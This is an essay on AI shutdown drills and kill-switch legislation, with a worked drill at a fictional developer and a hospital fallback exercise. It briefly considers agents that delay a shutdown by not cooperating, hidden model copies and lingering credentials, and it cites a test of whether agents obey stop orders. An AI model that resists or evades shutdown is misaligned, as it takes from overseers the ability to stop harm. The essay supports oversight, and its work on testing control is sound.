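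| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | No | No | Audit after an order |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Only to obey an order | No | No | Yearly audit of the company's own framework |
| SB 53 | Law in California | No | No | No | Published framework and incident reports |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | Yes | Demonstration | Not specified | Independent verification |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, for high-risk systems | General testing before sale | No | Technical documentation and incident reports |

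Both entries in the drill column are self-imposed company promises, and OpenAI has withdrawn its own. Governments have mostly focused on shutdown capability and on information after an incident. California's proposed demonstration is the main exception.

### Whether drills should be compulsory

Companies have too little reason to drill for the same reason that they hesitate to stop: much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose that an emergency has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, that a successful stop would avert $1 billion of harm, and that regular drills reduce the chance of a failed stop from 30% to 5%. The drills then avert an average of

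*0.01 × (0.30 − 0.05) × $1 billion = $2.5 million a year*

If drills cost $1 million a year and prevent $2.5 million in harm, society gains $1.5 million. A company that bears only a tenth of that harm saves $250,000 and loses $750,000 overall, so it will not hold drills unless someone makes it. Lawsuits such as the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack could make companies bear more of the harm, but managers may discount a lawsuit that is years away.

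A rule that applies to every large developer removes the fear of falling behind competitors, and it could also cover companies that a developer cannot command. A cloud reseller has little reason to call on its night staff for another company's drill, and may refuse unless a contract or law requires it to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to place security duties on services that host models and organisations that deploy them, as well as on developers. A duty to join shutdown tests would be a modest addition. Financial regulators already require yearly tests of trading firms' kill functions, and nuclear plants must hold large exercises every two years.

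Opponents can reply that nobody has measured the benefit. The fall in the failure rate from 30% to 5% is an assumption, and if drills reduced it by only ten percentage points, the benefit would be $1 million and the programme would break even. Research on exercises gives little help, since most studies asked participants how they felt. This is a serious objection to compulsory tabletop exercises but a weaker one to equipment tests, because an engineer who revokes a key and finds that it still works has discovered a fault.

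The cost of drills is a better argument for exempting small companies than for having no rule. With the original figures, drills are worth $1 million a year only if a stop would avert at least $400 million of harm. Stopping a chatbot that recommends recipes would avert far less. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold is crude, because a small company can run a dangerous agent, but a regulator could instead base the threshold on what the system can do.

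Drills could themselves cause harm by interrupting hospitals or leaving a service half restored. Legislators can avoid most of this by letting companies rehearse the complete stop on replicas and everything else on a small share of real traffic. They should also let companies keep technical details confidential, because a full account of a failed shutdown would help an attacker, and a capable agent might read it too. The AI Kill Switch Act already exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. The exemption is broader than necessary, since the public could safely learn how long a stop took and whether the company had repaired the faults.

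The hardest objection to mandatory drills to answer is that companies would learn to pass them. If the law punishes a failed drill, managers will choose easy scenarios, warn the staff and stop the clock early. Despite decades of inspection, nuclear plants' drill scores have become too uniform to tell the plants apart. A regulator can reduce the problem by penalising companies for skipping drills or leaving faults unrepaired, but not for finding faults. An outside evaluator could choose the date and part of the scenario, and plant an extra copy of the model for staff to find. Even so, officials might relax after a few good results.

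Another objection is political: practice makes any shutdown easier and quicker, including one that a government orders for bad reasons. Many security experts thought the June order was a mistake. But a duty to hold drills gives officials no new power to order a shutdown, and legislators can adopt one without the other. If they do create the power, limits such as the FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates protect against abuse better than a faulty switch, which would also fail in a real emergency.

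On balance, there is a good case for requiring the largest developers to test a complete shutdown at least once a year, with their resellers and an outside observer, and to report how long it took. The case for prescribing how staff train is weaker, and a regulator could leave that to the companies until there is better evidence.

Any such law should also cover officials, because testing Anthropic's switches would not have cleared up the confusion over what the government wanted in June. A department with the power to order a shutdown could rehearse every few months by calling each developer's duty line at an inconvenient hour and reading out a mock order marked as an exercise. The caller would then ask the person who answered to repeat which model must be shut down, for which users and by when.

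## A shutdown drill worked through from start to finish

Marlow is a fictional AI developer, and its figures are invented. Its only model handles about 2 million requests an hour. Customers send 60% of them through Marlow's own API, 25% through a cloud reseller called Eastcloud and 15% through another called Westcloud. Many customers use the model as an agent that manages their files and backups. Marlow has never tried its written shutdown plan, and sets aside six months to find out whether the plan works.

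### Choosing the emergency

A hazard analysis would give Marlow more to choose from than the last incident in the news. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and car-making, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, then list the actions each controller can take and the information needed to take them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe: nobody takes it, somebody takes it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. The analysts then work out how each could happen, and in doing so they find missing controls, such as an action nobody is assigned to take.

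*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an agent inside an AI company, and one of the actions it covers is shutting down the deployment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a coding agent. STPA's last category is for actions that stop too soon or go on too long. Carlucci and colleagues left it empty for the command that kills an agent, probably because they treated the command as a single event. Mylius filled it in with a shutdown that goes on too long. Mylius's approach suits Marlow better, because somebody has to keep the model off while customers are asking for it back.

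| What goes wrong with the stop | How it could happen at Marlow | Event for an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders it | Two teams get the alert, and each assumes the other is dealing with it | Send the alert to both teams |
| Somebody orders it needlessly | A customer's own clean-up job looks like an attack | Send an alert with a harmless cause that staff can verify |
| The order comes too late | The only person who may approve it is asleep | Start at 3 a.m. on a Saturday |
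| It ends too soon | A reseller restores the model after complaints | Have an "angry customer" phone the reseller |

A correct and timely order can still fail. Marlow is exposed to three of the causes that Carlucci and colleagues list: an order that has to pass through an intermediary, a stored credential that still works after the rules have changed, and a job that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped.

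Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in developers' published policies. The policies name someone who may allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who may pause or restrict that use. Companies may well have such a person without saying so. The finding is still a good reason for Marlow to begin with the question of who has authority.

The method produces far more scenarios than anyone can rehearse. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250, which they reduced to some 30 general types. They declined to rank them without a company's internal data. The list still has gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) caution in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their version does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, so Marlow has to consider those separately.

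The effort seems affordable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Although that judgment was made in hindsight, two part-time engineers cost little compared with one major incident.

Marlow ranks its scenarios by how fast the harm would grow and whether anything short of a full shutdown would be enough. It chooses a faulty update that makes agents delete customers' backups. The update has reached every copy of the model, so blocking a few accounts would not help. Marlow estimates that some customers would have no backup left 90 minutes after the first deletion, so it sets 90 minutes as the limit for the time to stop.

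### Stage one: a tabletop on authority and triggers

Marlow's on-call engineer, security lead, head of product and lawyer meet for two hours with a night manager from each reseller. Under the plan, only the head of product may order a shutdown.

Halfway through, the facilitator announces that a large customer is in the middle of a product launch. The head of product suggests leaving the agents on and watching them more closely. Mylius describes the same compromise in a scenario where staff detect data theft but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure. In that scenario, the security team has no authority to overrule the research managers. The facilitator therefore asks the security lead what happens next if the head of product disagrees with them, which the plan does not cover.

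The group does agree that the trigger will be agents deleting the backups of two customers who did not ask for it. The security lead also wants the on-call engineer to have the authority to stop the system. The head of product objects that this is unnecessary, claiming to be reachable by phone within five minutes. Nobody can prove otherwise, so they leave the rule unchanged and record the five-minute estimate to test in the next stage.

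### Stage two: a timed call-out

Marlow tells its staff and the resellers that a call-out will take place some time in March. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, the organisers make a test agent delete a dummy backup. The monitoring software raises an alert, and the on-call engineer reads it 12 minutes after the deletion.

The engineer then spends 26 minutes trying to reach the head of product, who has a new phone number. They take another 15 minutes to look at the evidence and agree to stop the system, so the decision takes 41 minutes in total.

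The engineer and a colleague call the two resellers at the same time. Eastcloud's night manager accepts the request after six minutes. Westcloud's manager takes 18 because the reseller's instructions don't explain how to check that a caller works for Marlow. The call-out ends once both managers have accepted, before anyone touches a switch.

These are probably best-case times, since staff expected a drill that month. Even so, the call-out has disproved the five-minute estimate, and it disrupted only one night's sleep. Marlow gives the on-call engineer authority to stop the system, and agrees with each reseller on a direct phone number and a way to verify callers.

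### Stage three: a live stop on a test copy

In April, engineers stop a full, customer-free copy of the service. Each reseller hosts a small part of it. Marlow's own servers take 9 minutes to stop, Eastcloud's take 16 and Westcloud's take 20. Staff then spend another 15 minutes confirming the stop by sending requests through every route and looking for an extra copy that the organisers have hidden.

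The test copy is also running 200 agents. Marlow orders half of them to stop and cuts the other half off without warning. An order lets an agent finish what it is doing, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that an unresponsive program can delay a shutdown indefinitely if the shutdown depends on its cooperation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns an ordinary agent task into a shutdown test by sending a stop order partway through, worded as an emergency halt, a production incident or a scheduled shutdown. The agent can check that the order is genuine. Marlow uses all three wordings, because an agent that obeys an emergency order might treat a scheduled one as less urgent.

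If Marlow cuts off an agent that is moving a file, the agent may have deleted the original without yet saving the new copy. Carlucci and colleagues list such half-finished operations among the ways a correct stop can do damage. The organisers therefore have some agents moving files when the stop comes, and count the files afterwards. If any are missing, Marlow has to change how its agents move files. A gentler stop would not solve the problem, because in an emergency there may be no time for one.

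### Stage four: a no-notice stop of real traffic

In June, Marlow stops the model for 1% of its customers, including some at each reseller, and an older model takes over. Marlow leaves out hospitals and emergency services. The customers have agreed to take part at some point during the quarter, but only the organisers, a safety lead and the engineer in charge of the older model know the date.

The on-call engineer gets an alert that looks real. Once the engineer orders a shutdown, the safety lead, who has been listening in, announces that this is a drill and that the order applies only to the 1%. The team makes the decision believing the danger is real, and no other customer loses the model. This works only if there is a delay between the order and the shutdown. If the engineer could stop the whole service alone with one command, the safety lead might speak too late. In that case, Marlow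 should mark the alert as a drill from the start, though it would then have no realistic figure for the decision.

Before the drill starts, the safety lead goes through a list of reasons to call it off. Hospitals do this when they hold drills on working wards. *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (2018) proposes listing in advance the conditions for cancelling, postponing or moving a drill, and adapting the list to each unit. *In Situ Simulation*, a guide on the emergency medicine website LITFL, suggests the number of patients and the ratio of staff to patients as criteria. Marlow's criteria are unusually heavy traffic, a missing engineer and any open incident.

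Cancellations will be fairly common if the hospital record is a guide. *Enhancing Safety of a System-Wide In Situ Simulation Program Using No-Go Considerations* (Minors, Yusaf and colleagues, 2023) followed drills for cardiac arrest in pregnancy at 11 New York hospitals, where staff checked 13 conditions each time. They completed 223 of 274 scheduled drills, or 81%. At that rate, Marlow should schedule five drills to complete four. The hospitals recorded no reason for 22% of the cancellations. Marlow should require a reason for every cancellation, because a team that dreads a drill can always claim to be too busy.

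Once the drill is under way, Marlow aborts it and gives customers the newer model back if:

- more than 5% of the group's requests fail in any one minute;
- a customer reports harm, or turns out to provide an emergency service;
- a real alert comes in from anywhere in the service;
- the safety lead loses contact with either reseller.

The first condition limits the damage to about 17 failed requests by the time the abort begins, since the group sends about 333 requests a minute. Engineers block the newer model for these customers but keep it loaded on the servers so that they can abort quickly. Stage four therefore doesn't test unloading, which is why stage three has to come first.

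The safety lead, the on-call engineer and both resellers' night managers may each call an abort without asking anyone. The *STPA Handbook* notes that this arrangement is fast, but that each person might assume somebody else will act. Marlow therefore makes the safety lead responsible for calling the abort, while the others are only allowed to.

### Ninety minutes on the clock

After stage three, Marlow can combine its measurements. The stops run in parallel, so only the slowest counts towards the total. Westcloud was the slowest, taking 18 minutes to accept the request and 20 to carry it out.

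| Step | First measurements | With stop authority and rehearsed contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Decide | 41 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Carry out | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Confirm | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Time to stop** | **106 minutes** | **62 minutes** |

The original plan runs 16 minutes over the 90-minute limit. Stop authority removes the 26-minute search for the head of product, and the rehearsed contacts remove the 18 minutes spent persuading Westcloud, both without new technology.

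Either change alone would bring the total below 90 minutes. Stop authority alone would cut it to 80 minutes, while rehearsed contacts alone would cut it to 88, leaving a two-minute margin that one unreachable engineer would use up. Marlow also has to rehearse with both resellers, because if it had sorted out only its contact at Westcloud, Eastcloud would have become the slowest at 22 minutes. On the first measurements, stopping the three routes one after another, as a tired engineer with a checklist might do, would take 69 minutes instead of 38 and bring the total to 137.

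The improved plan leaves 28 minutes to spare, but a failed check or a wrong estimate could use them up. If the final check finds a copy still running on Marlow's own servers, stopping it takes another nine minutes and checking again takes 15, which brings the total to 86 minutes. If the copy is at Westcloud, the total is 97 minutes and the stop comes too late. The limit is also only an estimate. If the backups run out after 60 minutes, the improved plan finishes two minutes too late.

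Marlow can protect itself against both problems with a partial restriction. The engineer can withdraw the agents' permission to delete files as soon as he or she reads the alert, then take the 15 minutes to decide about the rest. This may fail if agents keep using credentials stored before the change, so engineers should try it on the test copy. But it causes customers little disruption, and any agent it does stop can no longer delete files while the engineer decides.

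The 62 minutes is a sum of separate measurements. It includes 15 minutes for the decision, on the assumption that the engineer alone needs no longer than two people did. It leaves out the handovers, such as the time needed to tell the resellers that the engineer has decided. Marlow first runs all the steps together in stage four, and if that run takes 75 minutes, the plan should use that figure.

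### What to record

Marlow records the same five things in stages three and four, starting with whichever steps the exercise includes.

| Measure | How to record it | What to watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each step | From system logs and call records, on one clock | People's memories of when they decided |
| Traffic and agents still running | Every minute from the order to confirmation, as a share of the total | A few agents that do most of the harm |
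| Wrong or skipped steps | An observer follows the written procedure | Steps that the procedure itself leaves out |
| Time to restore | From the confirmed stop to normal service, with waiting requests cleared | A drill in which nobody has to approve the restart |
| Fixes closed on time | Fixes closed by their due date, divided by all fixes due | Due dates set far in the future |

The second measure shows why an average is not enough. In the first measurements, 40% of the traffic was still running nine minutes after the order and 15% after 22 minutes, and the last of it stopped after 38. The average weighted by traffic is 16.6 minutes, but an agent at Westcloud could go on deleting backups for the full 38.

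Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes similar measures for exercises involving several companies and a government coordinator, including the time until someone has assessed a report and how far the participants adopt the recommended protections. Mehta also proposes measuring the quality of a company's disclosures, which Marlow could do by checking whether its first message to customers was correct.

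The last measure is the only one that continues after the drill. The federal exercise doctrine in the *HSEEP Manual* (2020) includes tracking each corrective action until it is resolved. If the first three stages produce 12 fixes due by the end of May and staff close nine on time, the rate is 75%. But if one of the other three concerns the older model that is supposed to take over, Marlow should postpone stage four, whatever the percentage. Staff will also report more faults if nobody is looking for a culprit. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews without blame for this reason, and regular tabletops afterwards so that staff remember the lessons of earlier emergencies.

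### How a drill can do harm

Marlow's customers bear the most obvious risk. Stage four diverts about 10,000 requests in half an hour, and if the older model fails on 1% of them, 100 requests go wrong because of a drill. Most will be trivial, but Marlow can't know that beforehand, so it asks customers to volunteer and keeps the group small. A badly run drill also does harm later. Carlucci and colleagues list loss of trust as a consequence of needless stops, with people becoming less willing to give or obey the next order. A reseller whose customers suffered in June may be slower to answer in December.

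A real emergency could also begin during the drill, and staff might take it for part of the exercise. Marlow keeps one engineer out of the drill to watch the live service, and everyone has learned a phrase that means "this is real". Staff treat any alert as real until the safety lead tells them otherwise. This will sometimes cause an unnecessary scramble, but customers could lose their backups if staff mistook a real alert for part of the drill. For hospitals, the *In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2018) from SSIH, a medical simulation society, includes telling staff who are not taking part that a drill is under way and encouraging them, patients and families to raise concerns with a named safety lead. LITFL recommends also telling nearby patients, so that they do not think someone is dying in the next bed. Marlow's support staff are in a similar position, since they will be taking calls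 from confused customers. Marlow can give them a sealed explanation to open when the first call comes in.

Drills can also help attackers, because a night manager at Westcloud who has grown used to withdrawing a model when someone phones might do it for an impostor. The manager should call back on the agreed number every time, drill or not, and the minute this takes should count toward the measured time.

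By the third drill about deleted backups, engineers will have learned to check the backups first whatever the alert says, so Marlow should switch to another scenario from its hazard analysis before then.

Managers who are judged on drill times have a reason to prefer the familiar emergency. Mehta explains that banks face the same temptation because they can calculate the risk of their assets with their own models and choose assumptions that make it look small. International rules now limit the advantage by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests similar remedies for measures of AI risk, including standard scoring rules, outside audits, and publishing a company's own score beside the standard one.

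Marlow could let an outsider write one drill scenario a year and report its time on that scenario next to its time on one it wrote itself. Taking 45 minutes on its own scenario and 100 on the outsider's would suggest that Marlow has been writing scenarios that are too easy. It could also mean that the outsider chose something very unlikely, so anyone who reads the results should be able to see both scenarios.

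### A half-day version for a hospital

The hospitals that Marlow left out of stage four need their own drill for what to do when the model becomes unavailable, whether because of a fault, a decision by Marlow or a government order. They can't stop the model themselves and don't need to. Congress may make such government orders more common. McEachran lists an AI Emergency Button Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, as well as the AI Kill Switch Act.

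Suppose one hospital uses the model to sort referral letters from family doctors by urgency. About 30 letters arrive each hour. The fallback is for nurses to read the letters, which takes four minutes each. Two nurses can read 30 an hour, so in theory the plan works.

The hospital begins by listing everything that depends on the model. Mehta argues that emergency shutdown plans would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis, much as banks' "living wills" (plans for an orderly failure) are meant to do. The hospital might discover, for instance, that the appointment system accepts a letter only if it carries an urgency code from the model.

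One quiet morning, the IT department hides the model's results from the staff who normally use them. The staff know that a drill will take place that month, but not when. The model keeps sorting letters in the background, and a doctor acting as safety lead can still see the results. If the model has marked a letter as urgent and no nurse has read it within 30 minutes, the doctor pulls it out of the pile. Each such letter counts as a failure of the fallback, but the patient does not have to wait. The doctor ends the drill after three failures.

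The nurses don't start reading for 50 minutes, because the staff first assume the screen is slow and then have to find someone to release the nurses from other work. By then 25 letters are waiting. Two nurses can only keep pace with new arrivals, so the pile will still be there at the end of the day. A third nurse would clear it in an hour and 40 minutes.

The hospital needs only a few measurements: how long staff took to notice, when a nurse read the first letter, how many letters were waiting at the worst point, and how many urgent ones the doctor had to rescue. It should also practise bringing the model back into use. Some letters will then have two urgency ratings, one from a nurse and one from the model, and staff need to know which one counts. The safest rule is to use the more urgent rating until a doctor has looked at the letter.
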